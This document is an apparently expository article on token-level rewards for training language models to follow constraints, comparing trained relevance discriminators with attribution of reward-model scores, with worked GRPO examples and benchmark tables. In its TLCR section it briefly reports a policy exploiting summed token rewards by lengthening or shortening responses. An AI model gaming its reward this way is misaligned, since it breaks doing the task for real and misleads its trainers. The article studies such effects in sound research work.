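# Relevance discriminators for locating constraint violations, and how far token attribution can be trusted for reward shaping

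## Constraints, token rewards and relevance scores

Developers train language models to follow instructions partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model's responses are scored and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. When the instructions contain explicit requirements, such as a word limit or a banned word, the score usually applies to the whole response. A relevance discriminator is a second model, trained on labelled examples, that scores each word or part of a word by its relevance to one requirement. Training can then apply the reward or penalty specifically to the relevant words. Researchers disagree about whether these scores identify the right words, and even about which words should count as right.

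*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), which introduced one such discriminator, includes a response that breaks the constraint "do not use the word ride". The response is a short story about a girl named Lila who takes her bike to the park and lets it roll down a hill. The last sentence says that Lila "didn't just ride a bike" but learned to trust herself. A program that searches for the banned word finds it there and marks the response as a failure.

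The obvious candidate for a penalty is the word "ride". But one could also blame the way the sentence began, because in a story about a bicycle, "ride" was a natural next word after "Lila didn't just". The description of the wind in Lila's hair has no bearing on the constraint, yet the usual training method treats it the same way as "ride".

### Checking a response

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In the usual formulation, which Zhang (2026) sets out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, the situation is the prompt plus every token written so far, the action is the next token, and the reward arrives only after the last token. Responses to mathematical problems run from about 500 tokens to more than 30,000, so a single reward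 may have to cover thousands of choices.

A constraint is one checkable requirement on a response, and a set of constraints is a rubric. Shan and Shao (2026) call the items in a rubric criteria in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Simple programs can check some constraints. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) assembled 25 types of instruction that a program can verify, including forbidden words. Even these have edge cases. If an email must end with a particular sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, an exact match fails because of the formatting marks. If the word "ride" is banned, a crude search for its letters also flags "bride" and "pride", and someone has to decide whether "rides" counts. Zhou and colleagues added a looser check that strips formatting and opening or closing lines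 before searching again, but they warn that it will pass some responses that break the instruction.

No simple program can decide whether a text has a cheerful tone. For constraints like this, developers use a judge model, a language model that reads the response and the constraint and returns a verdict. The judge in *Rubrics to Tokens* answers yes or no, and is instructed to answer no for even a minor inaccuracy. Judges make mistakes, and a "no" on tone does not show which part of the response is at fault, whereas a search for a banned word also finds its position.

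### One number for every token

Training requires combining the verdicts on a rubric into a single reward. All-or-nothing scoring multiplies them, so a response gets 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. The satisfaction rate averages them, so a response that meets three of four constraints gets 0.75. The two scores can differ widely. On AdvancedIF, a test of instruction following, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met 71% of the individual constraints but met all of a prompt's constraints only 29% of the time.

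That gap makes all-or-nothing rewards sparse. Suppose a model meets each of five constraints 60% of the time, independently. It then meets all five only about 8% of the time, so eight responses to a prompt will more likely than not all score zero.

The satisfaction rate avoids this but is ambiguous. If a rubric has two constraints, avoiding the word "ride" and keeping to a word limit, a response that breaks only the first scores the same as one that breaks only the second. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to adding up points for satisfied criteria in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. Unequal weights would give these two responses different scores, but the total would still not show which text earned or lost the points.

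The reward then has to become an instruction to change the policy. A common way of doing this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage pushes a token's probability up and a negative one pushes it down, but the training objective rewards this change only up to a limit in each update.

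An invented prompt has four constraints: do not use the word "ride", stay under 100 words, write in the past tense, and end with a question. The policy writes four responses, and the first is a story like Lila's.

| Response | Constraints met | Satisfaction rate | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All except the ban on "ride" | 0.75 | +1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Ban on "ride", length | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
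| 3 | Past tense, closing question | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Ban on "ride" only | 0.25 | −1.41 | 0 | 0 |

With the satisfaction rate, the group mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.177, which gives the advantages in the fourth column. With all-or-nothing scoring, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that such a group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, however many of its responses were wrong.

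*DeepSeekMath* gives every token of a response that response's advantage. In the example, each token of response 1 gets +1.41, including "ride", so training makes the forbidden word more likely along with the rest of the story. Response 4 avoided the word, but each of its tokens gets −1.41. *CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a uniform advantage can reinforce text that violates a criterion and suppress text that satisfies one. Its version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so that groups with nearly equal rewards do not get too much weight, but this change alone still gives every token in a response the same advantage.

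However, an update can affect tokens differently even when they have the same advantage. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) compares token probabilities before and after a single GRPO update. Some tokens became more probable and others less, in much the same pattern whether the response's advantage was positive or negative. All tokens share the model's parameters, so changing one token's probability also changes others. Over many groups, every response containing "ride" loses a point, which lowers the word's average advantage. The uniform advantage therefore carries information about the word, but with a lot of noise. Token-level rewards are appealing in large part because they might provide the same information with fewer samples.

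### Credit assignment and attribution

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which actions are responsible for a reward. For a language model, the actions are usually tokens. One way to use these credit assignments is reward shaping, which adds or redistributes reward within the response to make learning easier.

Attribution starts from a model that has already produced a score, and divides that score among the parts of the model's input. Its simplest form is the leave-one-out score:

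leave-one-out score of a token = f(response) − f(response without that token)

Here f can be any measurement. *AttriBoT* (2024) removes passages from a model's context and measures the change in the log-probability of its answer. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, take f to be the output of a reward model, which scores responses. They replace the token with a padding token instead of deleting it, to keep the response the same length.

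Let f be the rule check for "ride", with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Lila's story gets 0, and the same story without "ride" gets 1, so the leave-one-out score of "ride" is −1. Every other token scores 0. These scores single out the violating word only because it occurs once. If the story used "ride" twice, deleting either occurrence would leave the other, so the check would still fail and every token would score 0, even though the response breaks the rule. Shapley values, which instead average a token's effect over many subsets of the text, would give each occurrence −1/2.

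The other difficulty is the amount of computation. A response of 500 tokens needs 501 runs of the scoring model, and training produces thousands of responses. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that the number of runs need not grow with the length of the text, provided that the higher-order effects of removing tokens fade quickly enough. Many practical methods use faster shortcuts such as gradients, which estimate the effect of a deletion from how the model's output responds to very small changes. Liaw and colleagues argue that these shortcuts have no formal guarantee of accuracy for modern models and can fail when pieces of the text interact.

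### What a coloured token map can mean

Researchers usually display token scores by colouring the response. In *Rubrics to Tokens*, the map of Lila's story shows a trained model's estimate of each token's relevance, with dark shading on "ride" and its neighbours. The maps in *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) look much the same, but their colours show how much the presence of a constraint in the prompt changes the probability that a teacher model gives to each token. A reader could take either kind of map as the answer to three different questions.

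One question is which text makes the response a violation. The answer depends only on the response and the constraint. In Lila's story it is "ride", which anyone can confirm by reading the story. The answer is less clear for other constraints. If a story exceeds its word limit, the whole story breaks the rule, and if a required phrase is missing, there may be no token to point to.

The tokens that a scoring model's output depends on may differ from the tokens that violate the constraint, because the model may be wrong about the constraint. A judge might, for example, associate bicycles with riding so strongly that it fails any story containing "bike". An accurate attribution of its verdict would highlight "bike", which would be useless for locating the violation. Researchers call an attribution faithful when it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible when it looks right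 to a person. For this judge, a map that highlighted "ride" would be plausible but unfaithful.

Neither answer shows which of the policy's choices caused the violation. Counterfactual resampling tests this by changing a token in the response, letting the policy continue from there, and comparing the outcomes. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) describes this kind of replay as the standard way to ask which tokens caused success or failure. Suppose the policy uses "ride" in one of ten continuations from the start of Lila's last sentence, but in nine of ten after "Lila didn't just". Those opening words raised the chance of a violation by 80 percentage points, and the choice of "ride" itself added only the last ten. Most of the causal responsibility would then lie with words that break no rule. The result also depends on the comparison, since, as Zhang points out, a different replacement token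 or a different way of continuing the text defines a different quantity.

Zhang warns against merging predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution into a single number called credit. Much of the argument over token rewards depends on distinguishing them, because a method that measures one well may measure another badly.

Advocates of trained discriminators hold that a model can learn from labelled examples to recognise the responsible text. *TLCR* (2024) applied the idea to general preferences, using labels taken from a stronger model's edits, and *Rubrics to Tokens* later applied it to individual constraints. Wu and colleagues see no need for a new model because a process reward model, which scores each step of a piece of reasoning, already contains the information, and attribution can extract it. Zhu and colleagues use the policy itself, giving more of a criterion's credit to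 the tokens where adding that criterion to the prompt most changes the policy's predictions. Sceptics of attribution reply that the methods that need little compute often misidentify what a model's output depends on, so using them to assign rewards can reward the wrong tokens.

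## The case for training a discriminator to find the responsible tokens

Advocates of relevance discriminators treat finding the responsible text as a reading skill, like a person's ability to spot "ride" in Lila's story. A rule or a judge model still decides whether the response meets the constraint, and the discriminator only has to locate the text that the verdict depends on. Developers collect the labels once, and the trained discriminator can then score every token of a new response in one pass per constraint. This takes little enough compute to do for thousands of responses during training.

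The advocates also argue that ordinary training wastes information by combining the separate verdicts on a rubric's constraints into one number. Zhu and colleagues start from the same complaint but don't train a discriminator. A discriminator lets training keep the verdicts separate and apply each one to a different part of the text.

### From whole sentences to single tokens

Early learned detectors of violations did not locate them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Constrained Interactive Recommendation with Natural Language Feedback*, built a system that recommends items over several rounds while the user comments in ordinary language. The system sometimes forgot what the user had already said, for instance about wanting ankle boots, and recommended something else. So they trained a discriminator to estimate the probability C that a recommendation violated an earlier comment,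 and subtracted a penalty from the ordinary reward r:

penalised reward = r − λC

The weight λ rises when violations exceed a chosen threshold and falls when they drop below it. The discriminator keeps training alongside the recommender, so it can learn to detect new kinds of violation as the recommendations change.

Zhang and colleagues extended the method to text generation, with a constraint against negative sentiment. There, C takes a complete sentence and returns one number, so the penalty falls on the whole sentence even if a single offensive word makes it unacceptable.

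*TLCR* ("token-level continuous reward") moved the discriminator's output down to individual tokens, but labels for training it were hard to get. Human preference datasets usually contain pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, without marking which words made the difference. Comparing the two directly does not help much, since two answers to the same question may have hardly a sentence in common.

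*TLCR* used GPT-4 to create a closer comparison. GPT-4 was given the prompt and both responses, and was told to work out why people preferred the chosen response and then improve the rejected one with as few changes as possible. A standard algorithm then found the smallest set of additions, deletions and substitutions that turns the rejected response into the revised one. Tokens that GPT-4 deleted or replaced were labelled negative, tokens it put in were labelled positive, and the rest were labelled neutral.

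Suppose a rejected response says the capital of Australia is Sydney, and GPT-4 changes only "Sydney" to "Canberra". "Sydney" is then a negative example and "Canberra" a positive one. If the response had instead left out something important, GPT-4 would have added text without deleting any. The added text would get positive labels, but no token in the original response would get a negative one.

The discriminator learns to output D, the probability that a token is positive, given the prompt and the text so far. Its training targets are 1 for positive tokens, 0 for negative tokens and 0.5 for neutral ones. During reinforcement learning, each token's reward is:

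reward = 2D − 1

This gives +0.8 when D is 0.9, zero when D is 0.5, and −0.8 when D is 0.1, so a token the discriminator is unsure about has little influence on training.

The experiments trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, and tested it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10. The model scored 4.68 when trained with one reward per response and 5.04 with *TLCR*. Rounding the *TLCR* rewards to +1, 0 or −1 lowered the score to 4.89, so the intermediate values seem to have helped. Another control used GPT-4's revisions as ordinary preference pairs, with one reward per response, and scored 4.21, so access to GPT-4's rewriting does not explain the improvement by itself.

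On held-out examples, the discriminator agreed with the labels 81.4% of the time. The labels came from GPT-4's edits, and no person marked individual tokens, so the figure measures how well the discriminator learned to imitate those edits. *TLCR* nevertheless presents it as evidence of alignment with human preferences.

The experiments also showed that a policy can exploit rewards that are summed over tokens. Training with only the positive rewards led the policy to write longer responses, which increased the total reward, while training with only the negative ones led to shorter responses.

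The discriminator in *TLCR* scores general quality, so each token gets one number that combines accuracy, spelling, helpfulness and everything else GPT-4 fixed. A developer cannot use that number to tell which tokens are relevant to the ban on "ride" and which are relevant to the word limit.

### Labels for one constraint at a time

*Rubrics to Tokens*, published in April 2026, made the constraint part of the discriminator's input. The model receives one criterion and one response, with an instruction to identify which tokens in the response are relevant to the criterion. It then outputs a relevance score between 0 and 1 for every token of the response. A rubric with four constraints needs four passes, and the same word can score high in one and low in another.

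The training set has 62,714 samples. It started with 22,656 examples from Tulu-3, a public collection of instructions and answers, and all 16,969 from HiR-16K, an earlier instruction-following dataset. Gemini-3-Pro and DeepSeek-V3 wrote additional responses to the HiR-16K instructions to vary the style.

Strong models follow most instructions, so their responses contain few violations to learn from. *Rubrics to Tokens* produced more in two ways. In minimal modification, GPT-5.2 takes a response that meets a constraint and makes the smallest edit that breaks it. For the ban on "ride", it might change "take the bike out" to "ride the bike". In constraint omission, the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct answers the prompt with one constraint removed from the rubric. It may then use "ride" because it wasn't told to avoid the word.

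Minimal modification produces two nearly identical texts that differ mainly at the violation, so it is clear what the discriminator should learn, but the failure is somewhat artificial. With constraint omission, the failures are ones a model produced during ordinary writing. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was also one of the policies in the later experiments, so some training examples resembled text that the discriminator would have to score.

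A language model then labelled the tokens. It first classified each constraint as global if it applies to the whole response, or local if it concerns a particular piece of text. It further divided local constraints into positive ones, which require something, and negative ones, which forbid something. The table applies this scheme to invented cases.

| Constraint | Type | Response | Tokens labelled relevant |
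|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a cheerful tone | Global | Cheerful or gloomy | All |
| Mention a bicycle | Local, positive | Mentions one | The text that mentions it |
| Mention a bicycle | Local, positive | Does not mention one | None |
| Do not use "ride" | Local, negative | Uses it | The text that violates the ban |
| Do not use "ride" | Local, negative | Does not use it | None |

Word limits and other counts apply to the whole text, so if a story is too long, the scheme labels every token in it as relevant. If a required phrase is missing, the scheme labels no token as relevant. It is hard to say which text is at fault in these cases, so the labels are set by convention, and they leave the discriminator with nothing to locate.

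For local constraints, the annotator had to copy the relevant text exactly, as "a continuous, complete sentence or phrase". A program then matched the copied text to tokens and labeled those tokens 1 and all others 0. Because the instructions asked for a whole sentence or phrase, the words around a single forbidden word can also be labeled 1.

The discriminator learns these labels by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For a token with label l and predicted relevance p, it is:

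loss = −[l log p + (1 − l) log(1 − p)]

When the label is 1, the loss is about 0.11 for a prediction of 0.9 and about 2.30 for a prediction of 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalized much more than small errors. The model gets the lowest expected loss by predicting the probability that the annotator would have marked the token.

The discriminator for the two Qwen policies started from Qwen3-4B-Base, and the one for the Llama policy started from Llama3.2-3B-Base. Both are causal language models, so unless the implementation replaces the usual causal mask, a token's score can depend only on that token and the text before it. That text includes the criterion, which the prompt puts before the response. The formula for D in *TLCR* also excludes later tokens.

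This makes violations of some constraints harder to locate than others. When the discriminator reaches the word "ride", it has enough information to recognise a violation of the ban. If the constraint is to end with a question, the discriminator must score the opening words of each question before it has seen whether another sentence follows. Because it is a causal model, it can only estimate from the preceding text whether that question is the last. The annotator could label the final question correctly because they had the complete response, and the rule or judge that decides whether the constraint was met also checks the finished response.

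### From relevance to an advantage

A relevance score has no sign. It is high for the text that satisfies a positive constraint and also for the text that violates a negative one. *Rubrics to Tokens* takes the sign from the verdict, which is +1 if the response meets the constraint and −1 if it does not:

token reward = verdict × relevance

The next step standardises these rewards within the response, separately for each constraint. It subtracts the mean reward of the response's tokens and divides by their standard deviation. The result is a token-level advantage for that constraint. The method then averages over the constraints and adds the average to the usual response-level advantage from GRPO:

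total advantage = response-level advantage + 0.5 × average token-level advantage

Suppose a ten-token response violates its only constraint. One token has a relevance of 0.9 and the other nine have a relevance of 0, so the token rewards have a mean of −0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.27. The response did worse than the others in its group, so its response-level advantage is −0.8.

| | Violating token | Each other token |
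|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.9 | 0 |
| Token reward | −0.9 | 0 |
| Token-level advantage | −3.0 | +0.33 |
| Half of that | −1.5 | +0.17 |
| Response-level advantage | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Total advantage | −2.3 | −0.63 |

Ordinary GRPO would give all ten tokens an advantage of −0.8. Here, the violating token gets a penalty nearly four times as large as each of the others. The other tokens get a slightly smaller penalty than under ordinary GRPO, because standardising makes the advantages within a response add up to zero.

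Most prompts in this kind of training have several constraints, and averaging weakens the signal from each one. Suppose the same ten tokens answer a prompt with four constraints, and the response breaks only the ban on "ride". If the other three constraints are global and the discriminator gives every token the same relevance for them, subtracting the mean leaves zero, so they contribute nothing at the token level. Averaging over the four constraints then shrinks the token-level advantage of "ride" from −3.0 to −0.75, and the weight of 0.5 halves that to about −0.38.

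Whether this is enough depends on the response-level advantage. In the earlier example with four constraints, a story that broke only the ban on "ride" had the best satisfaction rate in its group and an advantage of +1.41. With the token-level term, the advantage would fall to about +1.04 for "ride" and rise to about +1.46 for every other token. Training would still reinforce the forbidden word, though less than the rest of the story.

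The method is most useful when rewards are sparse, as with all-or-nothing scoring. Under that scoring, every response-level advantage in the same group was zero, but the token-level term does not depend on the other responses. "Ride" would still get −0.38 and the remaining tokens about +0.04, so even a group without a fully correct response provides some information.

The response-level verdict also limits the harm the discriminator can do. If the discriminator scores the wrong token highly, that token receives the penalty, but the response still counts as a failure. A model that directly predicted good and bad tokens, as in *TLCR*, could assign a positive reward to the violation.

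### Standardising within each response

*DeepSeekMath* compares each response with the others in its group. *Rubrics to Tokens* considered standardising the token rewards across the group as well, but rejected this because responses differ in length.

If all tokens from all responses go into one pool, a response that supplies a fraction w of the tokens also supplies a fraction w of the mean:

pooled mean = w × (mean of this response) + (1 − w) × (mean of the others)

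The pooled variance is w times the variance within this response, plus (1 − w) times the variance among the other responses' tokens, plus w(1 − w) times the squared difference between the two means. As w approaches zero, the response's own rewards stop affecting the pooled mean and variance, so training evaluates its tokens only against the other responses' rewards.

In an extreme case, one response has 90 tokens and meets a global constraint, so each token gets a reward of +1. The other has 10 tokens and breaks the constraint, so each token gets −1. The mean reward over all 100 tokens is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so each token of the long response gets an advantage of +0.33 and each token of the short one gets −3.0. If the responses had been equally long, the advantages would have been +1 and −1.

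With pooling, longer responses dominate the mean and the standard deviation, which can make a short response's advantages too small or too large. *Rubrics to Tokens* concludes that pooling systematically suppresses the signal from shorter responses, but the formulas do not support a claim that strong. In this example, the advantage of each token in the short response is nine times as large as that of a token in the long one, with the opposite sign.

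Standardising within a response removes this dependence on the other responses. In the example, every token would get zero, because all the tokens within each response have the same reward. The policy would then learn the difference between the passing and the failing response only through the response-level advantage. *Rubrics to Tokens* keeps the response-level term at full weight because the token-level term, which compares tokens only within a response, cannot show that one response is better than another.

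*Rubrics to Tokens* trained three models with each kind of standardisation and reported seven measures for each model. Within-response standardisation did better than pooling on 20 of the 21 comparisons. On IFBench, a test of unfamiliar verifiable instructions, it raised the share of prompts on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct met every constraint from 30.95% to 34.69%. The exception was Llama3.2-3B-Instruct on the benchmark MulDimIF, where pooling scored 69.42% against 68.58%.

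Compared with ordinary all-or-nothing training, which has no token rewards, the pooled version did better on 10 of the 21 measures, worse on 10, and the same on one. Both token-level versions used the same discriminator, so its relevance scores brought no consistent benefit until the method also had a suitable way of turning them into advantages.

### Results on instruction following

The main experiments trained three small open models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, for 500 steps with eight responses per prompt. The benchmarks were Zhou and colleagues' IFEval and the more recent IFBench, MulDimIF and AdvancedIF. OpenAI's o3-mini judged the AdvancedIF responses.

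*Rubrics to Tokens* used four baselines. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses, and Direct Preference Optimization trains it on pairs of better and worse responses. The other two used reinforcement learning with response-level rewards only, one with all-or-nothing scoring and one with the satisfaction rate. The paper added its token-level term to each of these two. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which a model met every constraint, first without the token-level term and then with it.

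| Model | Response-level reward | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | AdvancedIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | All-or-nothing | 83.0 → 85.2 | 33.0 → 34.7 | 74.3 → 76.8 | 47.3 → 47.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Satisfaction rate | 84.3 → 85.0 | 32.3 → 34.0 | 74.4 → 76.3 | 46.0 → 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All-or-nothing | 79.7 → 82.3 | 32.0 → 32.3 | 69.4 → 71.8 | 32.1 → 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Satisfaction rate | 78.6 → 81.2 | 28.2 → 32.3 | 66.7 → 69.7 | 30.9 → 33.7 |
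| Llama3.2-3B | All-or-nothing | 76.2 → 79.5 | 24.2 → 26.2 | 66.8 → 68.6 | 35.3 → 38.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Satisfaction rate | 68.2 → 74.5 | 23.8 → 25.5 | 56.9 → 66.3 | 36.3 → 37.6 |

Every figure went up. *Rubrics to Tokens* also reports the share of individual constraints met for three of the four benchmarks, and that share rose in every comparison. Many of the individual gains are small, so the best evidence for the method is their consistency across models and scoring rules.

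*Rubrics to Tokens* reports average gains over the strongest reinforcement-learning baselines of 2.50 percentage points for whole prompts and 1.64 for individual constraints. Its published scores match these averages when each token-level version is compared with the baseline that has the same response-level reward. That comparison isolates the effect of the token-level term, but it includes gains over the weaker baseline. Comparing the better token-level version with the better baseline on each measure gives average gains of about 1.8 and 1.5 points.

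The largest gains in the table are measured against a baseline whose training collapsed. When Llama3.2-3B-Instruct trained on the satisfaction rate alone, its accuracy on the training prompts dropped sharply and its outputs became much more random, while the run with token rewards stayed stable. *Rubrics to Tokens* attributes the collapse to the ambiguity of the satisfaction rate. This explanation is plausible, but the same reward did not cause a similar collapse in the two Qwen models.

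Reinforcement learning itself accounts for most of the improvement over the original models. On MulDimIF, Qwen3-4B-Instruct went from 56.1% to 74.3% with an ordinary all-or-nothing reward, and the token-level term added another 2.5 points. Supervised fine-tuning and Direct Preference Optimization changed the original score by less than half a point.

*Rubrics to Tokens* also tested whether the gains depend on finding the right tokens by replacing the relevance scores with random, uniform and more crudely trained weights.

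### Other abilities, the token weight and the cost

Training on one skill can damage others, so *Rubrics to Tokens* tested the all-or-nothing version on mathematics and general knowledge, which the training did not cover. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved from 87.2% to 91.8% and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct from 36.6% to 40.0%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell by one point. Scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by half a point or less for all three.

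The clearest loss was on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, where Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 69.6% to 66.8%. The other two models barely changed. *Rubrics to Tokens* describes general ability as largely preserved, which is fair for two of the models. On these tests, it compares the trained models only with the originals, not with models trained by reinforcement learning without token rewards, so the results don't show whether the discriminator caused the gains in mathematics or the loss on MMLU-Pro.

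Performance is not very sensitive to the weight of the token-level term. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, *Rubrics to Tokens* compared weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, keeping the response-level weight at 1. All the nonzero weights matched or beat the baseline on the average of IFEval, IFBench and MulDimIF. A weight of 0.5 did best, and performance declined gradually above it.

The proposed explanation for the decline is that a large weight lets differences within a response outweigh the comparison between responses, so the policy overcorrects individual words at the expense of the response as a whole. Since the comparison of weights used three of the four benchmarks from the main results, a weight of 0.5 may be slightly better suited to those benchmarks than to new ones.

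The discriminator adds a modest amount of computation. Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct took 1,511 GPU-hours with it and 1,393 without it, an increase of 8.5%. Generating the responses took 1,161 of those hours, because a language model has to produce text one token at a time. The discriminator can process a finished response all at once, and it needs no gradients because it isn't trained during this stage. Leave-one-out scores would need a separate run of the scoring model for every token.

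These figures cover only the reinforcement learning. They exclude the work of training the discriminator, generating the failing responses and labelling the 62,714 samples with a language model. If the discriminator works on new constraints, a developer can reuse it in many training runs without repeating that work. *Rubrics to Tokens* lists building a discriminator that transfers between types of task without new labels as an open problem.

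## The case for attributing an existing reward model's score to tokens

Advocates of attribution think developers don't need the token labels that a relevance discriminator requires. A reward model computes its score from the response's tokens, so the score depends on some tokens more than others. If developers can measure that dependence, they can assign credit to individual tokens without new labels or further training. Wu and colleagues add that hand-labelling tokens at scale would be too expensive and that automatically generated labels are noisy. The argument assumes that the score depends on the words that make the response better or worse.

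Attention-based credit, an early method of this kind from 2024, divides the reward among tokens in proportion to the attention weights in the reward model's last layer. These weights determine how much the model draws on each of the other tokens when it processes a given one. The model computes them anyway, so the method adds almost no computation. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *SCAR* that the last layer leaves out most of the model's processing, and that attention weights are never negative, so they can't show that a word lowered the score. In one of their examples, a large share of the credit for a film review went to the final full stop.

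### From a step's score to its tokens

Wu and colleagues call their method Process-to-Token, or P2T. It starts from a process reward model's score for one step of a piece of reasoning. A token's influence is its leave-one-out score, with a null token that carries little content in its place, so a positive influence means that the token raised the score. P2T estimates the influence from the gradient instead of running the reward model once per token. The reward model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as each of those numbers changes. The estimate is:

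influence ≈ gradient · (token embedding − null embedding)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the token's embedding was (2, 1), the null token's was (0, 1), and the gradient was (−0.4, 0.3). The difference between the embeddings is (2, 0), so the estimated influence is −0.8, and replacing the token with the null token should raise the score by about 0.8.

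A forward pass through the reward model produces the score, and one backward pass produces the gradients for all the token embeddings. These two passes are enough to estimate how replacing each token would change the score, which would otherwise take hundreds of runs, one for each token. A process reward model scores each step separately, so a simple implementation might need one backward pass per step, but that is still far fewer than one per token. The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate between the token and its replacement, which can be badly wrong.

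P2T then discards the signs and turns the sizes of the influences into weights:

weight = |influence| / sum of |influence| over the step

token reward = step reward + 0.5 × weight × step reward

The table applies this to an invented four-token step that the reward model considers wrong, with a reward of −0.6.

| Token | Influence | Weight | Token reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.84 |
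| B | +0.1 | 0.1 | −0.63 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.63 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |

Every token keeps the full step reward, and the weights only add to it. Wu and colleagues chose this design because gradient-based influence estimates are noisy. An attribution error can make a token's reward at most 1.5 times as large and cannot change its sign. P2T adds the token reward to the usual GRPO advantage, which depends on whether the final answer is correct.

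For most tokens the adjustment is tiny. The weights in a step add up to 1, so the extra rewards add up to only half of one token's floor, or 1% of the total reward in a 50-token step. By this formula, P2T substantially changes the reward only for tokens that account for a large share of the step's influence.

### Results in mathematics

Wu and colleagues trained several small models with GRPO, first with a reward only for correct final answers and then with P2T added. The table shows the models' average percentage accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. Qwen3-1.7B appears twice because it can answer with or without reasoning at length first.

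| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with P2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 48.0 | 53.8 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.8 | 26.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.8 | 50.4 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning | 63.3 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, without reasoning | 40.0 | 47.8 | 53.0 |

P2T also raised the score on every benchmark, including five that involve images. The gains were generally larger on competition problems. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 28.8% to 40.3% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. In a separate run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, P2T reached GRPO's best accuracy on the 2025 examination in a quarter to a third as many training steps.

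Another experiment compared P2T with two other sources of token rewards on six mathematics and programming benchmarks. GRPO alone averaged 33.5%. PRIME, which keeps training a reward model alongside the policy, averaged 36.0%. SPRO, which derives token rewards from the policy's own probabilities, averaged 38.4%, and P2T averaged 40.7%.

The GRPO baseline did not use the process reward model, so some of P2T's advantage comes from the step scores and not from dividing them among tokens. The quality of the reward model also mattered. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, three different process reward models led to averages of 53.8%, 52.4% and 50.0%. This is consistent with the information coming from the reward model, but it also shows that P2T needs no labels only because someone has already trained a good reward model, usually on labelled reasoning steps.

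### The choice of null token

An influence is always relative to whatever replaces the token. Wu and colleagues tested four replacements with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and kept everything else the same.

| Replacement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8 |
| Average of all embeddings in the vocabulary | 52.5 |
| Vector of zeros | 51.4 |
| Marker that ends a turn in a conversation | 50.3 |

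All four did better than GRPO alone, which scored 48.0, but the choice among them made a difference of 3.5 points. They use the same gradient and differ only in the embedding that the formula subtracts from the token's own, so one reward model can produce four different token maps for the same response.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a good null token is irrelevant to what the reward model measures. The end-of-turn marker signals that a response is complete, which bears on its quality, so replacing a word with it adds information as well as removing some. The zero vector and the vocabulary average carry no such signal, but the reward model was not trained on them as inputs, which may make the estimate less reliable. The padding token is a real token that almost never appears inside a response. This explanation is sensible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and a different replacement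 might work better with another reward model.

### Discarding the sign

A token's influence is positive if the token raised the score and negative if it lowered it. Wu and colleagues tested a version of P2T that gave extra reward to tokens with positive influence and less to tokens with negative influence. Average accuracy fell from 53.8% to 52.6%.

In the four-token example, token B raised the score of a wrong step and token C lowered it by the same amount, yet P2T gives both a reward of −0.63. If the sign of a token's influence reliably separated good tokens from bad ones, ignoring it should have made training worse. The training result suggests that P2T is better at finding the tokens the reward model is sensitive to than at identifying which of them helped. Ignoring the sign also makes P2T resemble a relevance discriminator, since *Rubrics to Tokens* likewise multiplies an unsigned relevance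 by a verdict on a larger piece of text.

Another possible reason, according to Wu and colleagues, is that positive and negative influences within a step don't balance. The extra rewards always add up to half the step reward when the weights are unsigned, but their sum can be positive or negative when the weights are signed. The signed version may therefore have failed because it distorted the step's total. A 1.2-point difference between two averages is not enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

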